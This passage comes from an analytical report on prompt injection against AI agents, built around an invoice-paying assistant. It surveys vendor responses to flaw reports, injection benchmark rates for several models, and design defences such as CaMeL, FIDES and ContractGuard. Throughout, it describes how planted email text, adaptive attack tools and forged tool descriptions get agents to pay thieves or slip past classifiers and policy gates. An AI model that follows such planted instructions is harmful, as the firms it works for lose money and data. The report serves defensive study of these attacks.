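Some of these decisions follow from who controls the faulty component. Microsoft runs Copilot and Anthropic runs web_fetch, so each could repair its own service, whereas the flaws OX found were spread across other developers' applications. But Anthropic writes Claude Code, including its trust dialog, and still declined to accept TrustFall as its flaw.

For Claude Code, whether an attack gets around the dialog is a better guide to whether Anthropic accepts it as a flaw. Besides the flaw of October 2025, Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-33068, in which a project's settings could skip the dialog, and CVE-2026-40068, in which a project could be made to look like a folder the user already trusted. Rapid7, a security company, describes the second, which was fixed in version 2.1.84. The July patch to Claude Desktop fits this pattern, since users had no chance to review the prompt.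 The exception is the automated server, where no dialog appears but Anthropic has not accepted Adversa AI's report.

A vendor is also more likely to accept a flaw if a small fix is possible. Anthropic could close the gap in web_fetch by removing one exception, whereas LayerX thought its finding would require limiting the model's autonomy or redesigning how tools trust one another. But Adversa AI proposed a fairly small fix to Anthropic without success, and Microsoft accepted the Word attack as its flaw without having a complete fix.

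Anthropic mostly seems to accept a report when its software has broken a rule it was supposed to enforce. Web_fetch had a rule about which addresses it could open, and Claude Code had a rule that nothing in a project would run before the user accepted the project. No rule kept calendar events away from powerful extensions, so the calendar attack didn't break one. Microsoft appears more willing to accept a report because of the harm alone, as it did with EchoLeak and the Word document.

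These are a handful of cases, most of them about Anthropic, and researchers have more reason to publicise a refusal than a routine fix. The cases also provide little evidence about OpenAI, although *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed critical flaws in coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

If the software company behind the invoice assistant took Anthropic's approach, its answer to a report would depend on what it had promised the application would do. If the application was supposed to pay only accounts that the firm had approved, and an email got around that check, the company would have a bug to fix. If there was no such check, the company could reply that the assistant had read the email and paid the invoice, as the firm had allowed it to do.

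## Can the provider guarantee that the model ignores planted instructions?

If the software company has built no check on payees, the firm has to rely on the model not to be fooled by the email. The provider could make this safer by training the model until it no longer depends on emails being clean, or by putting a filter in front of it to remove hostile text. Providers do both, and tests from 2026 show that the best models have become much harder to hijack. But in one of those tests, a better attacker raised one model's failure rate from under 3% to over 90%, which helps explain why providers publish failure rates and don't offer guarantees.

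### Teaching a model to rank its sources

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the sources of instructions, but a model follows that ranking only as far as its training has taught it to. In 2024, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace described a training method they called the instruction hierarchy. They generated conversations in which a low-ranking message, such as the text of a web page, contained an instruction that clashed with the task, and trained the model to answer as if that instruction were absent. Other examples contained low-ranking instructions that fitted the task, so that the model would not learn to ignore all of them.

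Developers also run automated attack tools against an agent, collect every injection that succeeds and retrain the agent on the collection. A larger collection can give weaker protection, as *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

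The gap is 19 against 11 on only 40 test tasks, so it could be due to chance. The researchers had also chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break. But the larger collection produced the weaker model in three of their four setups. They suspect that an attack tool finds one trick that works and then rewords it thousands of times, so the retrained model learns to resist that trick and little else. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks.

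The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves what the user asked for. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so the drop in successful attacks did not come from refusing tasks.

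Checking whether an action matches what the user wants suits the invoice assistant better than relying on a memory of past attacks, because the check can work on wording that nobody has seen before. But the firm asked the assistant to pay suppliers' bills, and a payment to a thief's account can look like one of those payments.

### Screening the input and the actions

A filtering classifier scores each piece of text, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also more genuine messages. If the firm receives 5,000 emails a year and the filter wrongly stops one in 200, it will hold back 25 genuine emails, some of them invoices. Someone at the firm would have to check each one, or some suppliers would go unpaid.

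Anthropic's "probes" inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In auto mode, a classifier also screens the actions the model proposes. It can therefore still stop a theft if the probes miss a planted instruction in an email, although it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of human approvals.

In contract terms, the probes are the filter that would have to satisfy the assumption in the model's contract by delivering clean content in every run. The action classifier supports the guarantee that the assistant as a whole makes only authorised payments, but it does not guarantee anything about content.

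### Fable 5.1 and the Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports tests on several surfaces, the settings in which an agent works. One test, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, covers coding, computer use (operating a screen as a person would) and tool use, which is the closest to what the invoice assistant does. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

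The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models, then replayed them against new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, in which an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. The September version of the test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the attacker's chance of success rose to 4.8% against Opus 5 and was 1.0% against Fable 5.1.

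Anthropic's other tests used 200 attempts per scenario for coding and computer use, and ten per scenario for the browser. The table gives the September results. All the models had extended thinking switched on, which lets them reason before they act.

| Surface and attacker | Safeguards against injection | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | None | 1.0% | 4.8% |
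| Coding, older attacker | None | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.68%; 27 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Probes | 2.05%; 18 of 40 | 0.39%; 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | None | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Probes | 12.80%; 36 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
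| Browser | None | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 |
| Browser | Auto mode, including probes | 0%; 0 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The benchmark result for tool use looks very good for the invoice assistant. Even with 15 attempts, attackers had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. But those attackers used a fixed collection of attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security because a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that many defences that seemed effective at first worked poorly against more varied attacks and data. Anthropic also tested coding and computer use with an attacker that improves through practice, but its card reports no such test for tool use.

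### A better attacker and an older model

In the coding tests, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs unchanged against new ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 scenarios, the original version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%.

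Anthropic regards this as a stress test because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair point about a system that a firm built for itself, but if a software company sells the same invoice assistant to thousands of firms, a thief can buy a copy and practise on it in private.

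The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The filter is useful, but it falls far short of delivering clean content in every run.

Anthropic says an attack has to defeat the probes and the action classifier "independently". Its coding figures suggest caution about assuming that separate safeguards fail independently. If the probes stopped the same share of successful attacks whichever model was behind them, that share would be roughly constant. Against the stronger attacker, they prevented about 80% of successes on Opus 5 but only about 19% on Claude Sonnet 5, which was much harder to hijack in the first place. The attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 seem to have been largely ones that the probes also missed. (Anthropic may use different probes for different models, which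 would also produce a gap.)

Fable 5.1 did not produce most of the answers in the coding tests, which also complicates its figures. Anthropic has separate classifiers for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology, and when one blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. In the test with the older attacker, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses and obeyed the attacker 9.77% of the time. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without a hijack, and all the successful attacks came through the older model.

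This does not show that Fable 5.1 has a failure rate of zero. The classifier did not choose requests at random, and it may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Shade had also trained against earlier models, so it may have been best at attacking the kind of model that took over. The combined system matters most to a customer, and in that system a safeguard against one danger made another worse. An attacker might be able to trigger the switch by planting text that looks like a request for help with hacking.

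### How far the rates have fallen

The July results compare Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 on the same tests, with thinking on and no safeguards against injection. The share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, was far more vulnerable, with 17.8% of single attempts succeeding in computer use without safeguards.

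More recent releases continue the trend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so a model can get better at resisting planted instructions without getting better at refusing malicious users. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 improved too, which matters because firms often use cheap models for repetitive work such as reading invoices.

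OpenAI's models did less well on the July benchmark. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, almost the same as for GPT-5.5 (20.8%). The figures for the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards, so the gap between the models themselves could be larger.

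*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 failed rarely when the attack came directly through the chat and more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests, such as requests to help commit fraud, more safely in agentic settings. In those cases the user is asking for the harm, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave when an honest user's agent reads a hostile email.

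A model that does well against planted instructions in one setting may do worse in another. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. A month later, browser attacks on the same model succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

### Two hundred attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

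1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

For Opus 4.6 in computer use, *q* was 17.8%. With 200 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.822^200, which differs from 100% only in the seventeenth decimal place. The rate that Anthropic reported at 200 attempts was 78.6%, which is what 11 broken scenarios out of 14 would give. (Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios.)

The formula fails because scenarios differ. Suppose each attempt succeeds 22.7% of the time in 11 scenarios and never in the other three. The average for a single attempt is then 17.8%, and after 200 attempts the attacker has broken the 11 weak scenarios and none of the others, which gives 78.6%. In general, the chance of success averaged over scenarios with different rates is

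1 − average of (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*k*

This is never higher than the figure the simpler formula gives for the average rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark, a single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give about 38% within 15 independent attempts, but the reported figure was 20.0%.

Successful attacks can be concentrated in very few scenarios. In the July computer-use test, the 0.54% rate for Opus 5 corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. The average would badly understate the danger to a firm whose setup resembled that scenario, while a firm whose setup resembled one of the other 13 might be safe from this attacker for years. In the example with 11 weak scenarios, an attacker would have a 92% chance of breaking any given one within ten attempts.

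The software company can therefore learn little about its own assistant from the average rate. To learn more, it would have to test the finished product, with its particular tools, instructions and types of email.

### What can zero successes show?

Testers at Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded. If attempts were independent and each had probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

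If the 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound is about 0.4%. But if an attack that fails once in a scenario nearly always fails there again, further attempts in that scenario add little information. In the extreme case, the sample is effectively 72 scenarios, and the bound is about 4%. The right bound probably lies between the two, but given how Opus 5's failures clustered, 4% seems the better figure for a contract. For Fable 5.1 in the browser with auto mode, no attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts over 110 scenarios, so the upper bound is about 0.3% if we count attempts and 2.7% if we count scenarios.

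In the public challenge, some 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant. This gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate if each email counts separately. But all the emails went to one assistant with one secret, and if they count as a single scenario, the challenge puts almost no limit on the rate for other assistants. It is still good evidence that this assistant was hard to break for the people who tried.

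These bounds also hold only if attacks on the firm closely resemble those the testers wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, in its notes on alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### The case for a bounded promise

OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thinks it may never be fully solved. David C of the NCSC reached much the same view by looking at how models are built. If they are right, a provider can't honestly promise that its model will ignore every planted instruction, though it might still promise that the model will rarely follow one.

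The published rates make that worth considering. Suppose attackers send the firm's mailbox 100 hostile emails a year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of success, which is Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. The annual chance of at least one theft is then about 10%. If a typical theft costs $20,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, which a provider could add to its price. For the randomly chosen mailbox in the earlier example, which receives a hostile item about once in 20 years, the expected loss is $1 a year.

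Cloud providers already make promises of this kind. They commit to keeping a service running for, say, 99.9% of each month and credit customers when they fall short. A model's provider is also better placed than the firm to reduce the risk, because it sees attacks on many customers and can retrain the model or update the probes for everyone.

However, attackers adapt to what a provider promises, while server failures usually don't. A provider that had set its price using the older coding attacker would have expected 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 to succeed, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93%. Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time. If 1,000 firms each had an independent 10% chance of a theft every year, the provider could expect to pay for about 100 thefts a year. If there were instead a 10% chance each year that someone would find wording that worked on every firm's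 assistant, the average would still be 100, but the provider would pay for none in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. The second case is a serious possibility because every customer uses the same model.

For some products, a promise that covers a limited loss for a limited time seems feasible on current figures. An open-ended promise about the failure rate doesn't seem feasible, because nobody knows how to measure that rate against future attackers.

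### Terms of the promise

A probabilistic guarantee needs a stated set of attackers and a limit on their attempts. In symbols, for every attacker *a* in a set 𝒜, the provider promises that

P(at least one hijack in *k* attempts by *a*) ≤ ε

A promise that holds "for every attacker" is much stronger than a benchmark average. A test measures how well particular attackers did, and the most successful attacker in 𝒜 must do at least as well as the best one tested. So testing can show that the promise is false, but it can't prove it true unless 𝒜 contains only the attackers tested.

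The provider would have to settle the following points.

| Term | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Whether it includes payments on false invoices that contain no instruction | The injection tests count only planted instructions |
| System | Model version, settings, safeguards and any model that may take over | Opus 4.8 gave most of the answers in Fable 5.1's coding tests |
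| Surface | Tools, browser, screen or code | Fable 5.1's benchmark rate ranged from 0.0% to 4.1% |
| Attempts | Number allowed, and over what period | Opus 4.6 went from 17.8% to 78.6% between one attempt and 200 |
| Attackers | Fixed attacks, or ones that adapt to this product | A stronger attacker broke all 40 coding scenarios on Opus 5 |
| Unit | Emails, customers or scenarios | The upper bound for 720 failures is 0.4% or 4% |
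| Genuine work | Share of real invoices the assistant must still process | A model that pays nothing is never hijacked into paying |
| Expiry | Date of the next test | Attackers improve after the provider publishes its figures |

Customers might overlook how much a model's settings affect its resistance to planted instructions. Gray Swan found that thinking had been switched on in some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking". In the corrected computer-use test, 3.57% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without thinking, compared with 0.18% with it. An integrator that switched thinking off to save money could unknowingly leave the tested configuration.

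The promise assumes a limit on the number of attempts, and the integrator can help enforce that limit. The invoice application could accept only a few emails a month from unknown senders, or stop processing a sender's messages after the probes flag one. A thief could use many addresses, so the limit has to apply to the whole mailbox. The integrator has no similar way to enforce the assumption about who the attackers are, so whoever accepts the promise bears the risk that it is wrong.

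Suppose the provider promised the firm that the chance of a hijack in any month was at most 0.5%. To confirm this from its own experience with the usual 95% confidence, the firm would need about 600 months, or 50 years, without a hijack.

A promise to pay a fixed sum for each hijack would be easier to enforce. The firm would only have to show that the assistant had followed a planted instruction, which it could do with the stored email and the payment log. The provider would bear the risk of having misjudged the hijack rate. It would presumably want a cap on each payment, and could offer better terms if the application blocked payments to accounts that the firm had not approved.

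## Can the integrator build an application whose safety does not depend on the content?

The software company can build that block without the provider's help. Ordinary code can refuse payment to any account that isn't on a list the firm has approved and the model cannot edit. The guarantee *s*, that the application pays only authorised payees, then holds regardless of what the emails contain.

The list only restricts who gets paid. A hijacked assistant could still forward a bank statement or send a supplier confidential figures, and the firm can't approve in advance every sentence the assistant might need to send. Since 2025, researchers have built more general designs that limit how far outside text can influence any action. These stop most or all of the attacks in standard tests, but they can leave work unfinished and can't detect a false invoice. They also rely on new assumptions about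 the user's request, the policies and the tools.

### Planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), never shows untrusted text to the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and adds a step that checks its plans before any tool runs. If the firm asked the invoice assistant to pay this week's bills, CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

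1. A planning model reads the firm's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: search the mailbox for invoices, extract the supplier, amount and account number from each one, and pay it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and calls the mailbox tool.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each email and returns the three values. The interpreter stores them in variables that the planning model never reads.
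4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The tags carry over to anything the program computes from those values.
5. Before the payment tool runs, a policy written in code inspects the proposed payment and its tags, then allows or refuses it.

CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They address Hardy's problem with the compiler fairly directly, because the interpreter always has a record of whether an account number came from the firm or from an email.

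When the hostile email arrives, only the second model reads the planted instruction. That model can't pay anyone or change the plan. The worst it can do is return the attacker's account number as if it were the supplier's, and the tag will still show that the number came from an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an assistant has to send a message to an address given in a hostile email. The planted text could not change the message's subject or body, but the address remained untrusted, so the system still needed a policy on whether to use it.

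Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable policy for payments, which in their temporal logic reads

AG(send money → ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The policy stops the theft, but it would also stop the firm from paying any genuine invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The software company therefore has to relax the policy, for example by taking the account number from the approved list and accepting the amount from the email. Even then, the email determines which supplier on the list gets the money, so a strict interpreter would also treat the account as tainted unless the policy made an exception for listed accounts.

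### The right account and the wrong amount

Suppose the firm owes a supplier $940 and the supplier dishonestly invoices it for $9,400. The email contains no instruction. The second model extracts the total correctly, the interpreter tags it correctly, and the supplier's account is on the list. The policy has to accept amounts from invoices, so the assistant overpays by $8,460. The assistant's guarantee still holds, because *s* concerns who receives the money, not how much.

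*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls this a value attack and tests it on agents that operate a computer. CaMeL-style designs for such agents restrict the type of answer that can pass from the untrusted side to the planner. This makes it hard for an attacker to insert an instruction but doesn't help when the answer itself is false. In one test, the user asks the agent to unsubscribe from a set of newsletters, and the attacker adds another newsletter whose unsubscribe link leads to a malicious site.

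In all of these tests, the agent could also have found the correct value elsewhere in its environment. The firm may also have a second source in its purchase orders and delivery records. If the application paid only invoices that matched an order, it would not pay the $9,400 bill. An emergency plumber's bill may have no matching order, so a person would have to approve it, or the firm could set a spending limit and accept the risk on bills below it.

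### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads any data, which makes it awkward for tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives the planner more freedom. Information-flow control means labelling data and restricting where it may go based on its label. In FIDES, one label marks an item as trusted or untrusted, and another lists the people who may read it. Anything derived from several items is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

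FIDES then applies two policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to take it and all its inputs are trusted. Information can be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. As in CaMeL, untrusted results go into variables outside the planner's context, but the planner can open one. After that, everything in its context counts as untrusted, so the first policy blocks consequential actions.

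The planner can also send a question to a separate model that must pick from a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, so a policy may accept that answer where it would reject free text. This method suits choosing a supplier, because a hostile email can make the separate model pick the wrong one of the firm's 40 approved suppliers but cannot add a new account.

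Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but practical attacks got past every planner tested, including FIDES, when the policy checks were switched off. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text was not enough without rules about what the text could affect.

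Costa and colleagues' secrecy proof covers the direct flow of confidential data to outsiders, but not what an outsider might infer from the order of the agent's actions. If the agent delays payments whenever the bank balance is low, a supplier could learn something about the balance from the delay. Non-interference would rule this out, but the researchers consider it too restrictive because, once the agent has read something confidential, it would forbid almost any action that outsiders can observe.

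### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

A cruder rule, which needs no labels, is that an agent may read private data, read text from untrusted sources or send information to outsiders, but should never be able to do all three. Willison called the combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. To steal private data with planted text, an attacker needs the agent to read the text, access the data and send it out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak.

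The invoice assistant has all three, because it reads both confidential email and strangers' email and can reply to both. Even if it could not reply, it could send data out in a payment reference, which can carry text to the payee. The software company could give the assistant a separate mailbox for invoices and no access to the firm's other correspondence, but the assistant could not then check a disputed bill against the emails about it. It could also still pay a thief, since that requires no private data, so the firm would need the list of approved accounts as well.

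Dividing the work between agents introduces another weak point. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system of several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. In the few attacks that succeeded, one agent copied text from a website into the instructions it wrote for a second agent, whose planning model then treated that text as a trusted request. No attack succeeded when the researchers passed the website's text through a separate data channel. A firm that uses one agent to read invoices and another to pay them should therefore have the first pass on the extracted values as data, never as part of a written request.

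### Contracts for agents

Several systems from 2026 specify what an agent may do in a form that software can check. Two of them use the term "contract" for this specification, and one uses assume-guarantee contracts.

ContrAgent, a framework by Xiao and colleagues, compiles assume-guarantee contracts into a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. One of their contracts requires approval before any refund and sets a limit of $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund even after approval. The monitor blocks any event that permanently violates either the assumption or the guarantee. A failed assumption can therefore stop the payment, whereas under the invoice assistant's contracts a hostile email excused every component from its guarantee. But the monitor can enforce only assumptions that a mechanical test can check, such as that a tool's output contains a certain pattern, and no such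 test will identify a dishonest invoice.

On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent's contracts cut attack success from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts blocked an action if its target had first appeared in a tool's output, the user hadn't named it, and it wasn't among the task's legitimate targets. The researchers took some of those legitimate targets from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which makes the result look better, although a firm with a list of approved accounts would have similar information. Of the attacks that still worked, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the rest used only legitimate values.

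*APEX* (2026) derives its contract from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for each input, so an invoice could supply the amount of a payment but not the account number. One check traces each proposed value back to a permitted source. Another replaces bits of untrusted text that the task doesn't need with random markers. If a marker turns up in a proposed payment, the agent must have used text the task didn't need.

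APEX's guarantee explicitly excludes harm that the request itself allows, such as a misleading reply when the user has asked the agent to answer from an email thread that an attacker controls. The inflated invoice is the same kind of harm. The guarantee also assumes that the contract reflects what the user meant and that the defending agent chooses correctly when several values fit a description.

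*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) replaces handwritten policies with a system that learns from past runs which sequences of actions, and which sources for their inputs, are normal. A classifier decides the clear cases, a list of known values settles some of the others, and an AI judge handles the rest. On held-out runs, the system blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. The headline figures of 94.3% and 95.1%, on AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, come from a version that the researchers fitted on the same runs they tested it on.

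The judge looks for commands in text that should be purely descriptive. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number, which is the firm's main worry. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each value came from, and only partly checks those reports.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with rule-breaking in general. A model drafts a plan, and an automated verifier checks every path through it against formal rules before any tool runs. A monitor then checks each call in case the agent departs from the plan. The researchers recorded no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing their results.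 The more informative finding is that agents with a verified plan usually finished more tasks within the rules than agents with other safeguards.

| System | Assumes | Promises | Security result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues | Correct contracts and an assumption that software can test | To block tool calls that break a contract | Attack success fell from 18.0% to 5.3% | 71.8% with GPT-4o, against 72.6% unprotected |
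| *APEX* | An honest request, a trusted list of tools and a faithful contract | To block actions and values that the request did not authorise | 0% attack success on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth | 86.6% on AgentDojo, against 88.7% unprotected |
| Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and Iqbal | A trustworthy user and tools, and past runs that resemble future ones | No strict guarantee | 93.2% of attacks blocked on held-out runs | 87.1% of legitimate runs allowed |
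| Soteria, by He and colleagues | Accurate tool contracts and complete rules | To block tool calls that break a rule | No rule violations; no injection test | 88% of airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, against 52% unprotected, counting only runs without violations |

### Unfinished work and extra approvals

How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *APEX*'s tests, CaMeL completed 76.3% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about 12 percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent. Sequeira and Iqbal found that it blocked 99.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn together but completed only 31.0% of the legitimate tasks. It also took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for one version of their own system. Paying invoices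 is repetitive work whose steps a planner can mostly foresee, so the firm might do better than 31%, though a general office assistant might not.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, put the loss from strict designs at up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. But they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a task as failed when a policy blocks an action that a person could have approved, and many real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. When they allowed for human approval, basic information-flow control cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans and completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help.

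Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But it also marks everything in the email as trusted, including any line the user didn't notice. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on runs without attacks and assumed users would give them. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so an endorsement may be a weak safeguard when the email comes from a stranger.

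### Strangers can write tool descriptions too

The main objection to all these designs is that they move trust instead of removing it. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) makes this argument about a gate that hides dangerous tools from the model unless the task requires them and the user has authorised them. A model can't call a tool it can't see, even if an attacker has completely fooled it. But the gate relies entirely on a declaration of what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. An attacker who can alter that declaration can get past the gate without fooling the model.

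The most effective forgery in the tests presented a dangerous tool as able to achieve the user's goal in a single step, so the gate selected it as the shortest route. Merely relabelling a dangerous tool as low-risk had little effect, because the label did not make the tool a shorter route to the goal.

The invoice assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the software company adds a plug-in whose description states that it returns verified supplier accounts, and the policy accepts verified accounts. If the description is false, or the plug-in copies account numbers from emails, the policy will approve a payment to the thief. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, APEX assumes the same of its list of tools, and Soteria requires accurate tool contracts. In an application assembled from other companies' MCP servers, outsiders write many of those descriptions.

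Policies and trust labels have the same weakness. ContrAgent and Soteria both use a language model to help turn written rules into formal ones, so an error or a planted line in the source document could end up in the policy unless a reviewer notices. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that an attacker who compromises a source with a trusted label can evade controls that apply only to untrusted ones. This may have happened in APEX's tests, where attacks succeeded against CaMeL 13.8% of the time on a benchmark that places attackers' tools alongside the legitimate ones, compared with 1.1% on AgentDojo.

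Iyer and Suresh Babu's remedy, ContractGuard, checks who signed each declaration, compares its contents with a signed reference copy, and discards any effect of a tool that its declaration doesn't list. They tested it on a simulated set of 100 tools, eight of them high-risk. For each of the eight, they tried every combination of forgeries in their model, 256 in all. With no protection, or with only some of the checks, the attacker could reach seven of the eight tools; the task legitimately allowed the eighth, so reaching it didn't count. With all the checks in place, no combination worked. On each of six commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the one-step forgery succeeded in all 24 trials without ContractGuard and in none with it.

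The search was exhaustive, so this is stronger evidence than a sample of attacks, but only for the forgeries in the model. ContractGuard depends on the reference copy being intact. A signature shows only that a description hasn't changed since someone signed it, not that it was true at the time.

The objection is correct, but moving trust can still be worthwhile. Anyone can send a new email, and the firm has no agreement with most possible senders. A tool description rarely changes, and the software company can review it once, pin the version and ask its maker to take responsibility for it. The company must still trust the maker, but it has at least chosen to deal with them.

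### What agent programs enforce

Most existing agents enforce much less than these designs would. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent programs and found 496 places where the code calls a model and acts on the reply. Of the model outputs at those places, 48% could steer the program or run as code, and 73% of those would take effect without a person seeing them first.

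The researchers judged whether the checks were adequate against a standard that didn't come from the code. One AI agent described what each model call was for, and a second, which never saw the code, worked out what the program ought to require before, during and after the call. Human reviewers checked this work. The programs had checks both before and after the call in 82% of the places where they called a model, but they failed to meet 63% of the expected requirements, and only 5.3% of places met all of them. The 63% includes requirements that the programs checked only partly or too late. The standard also reflects the researchers' judgement of what a program needs.

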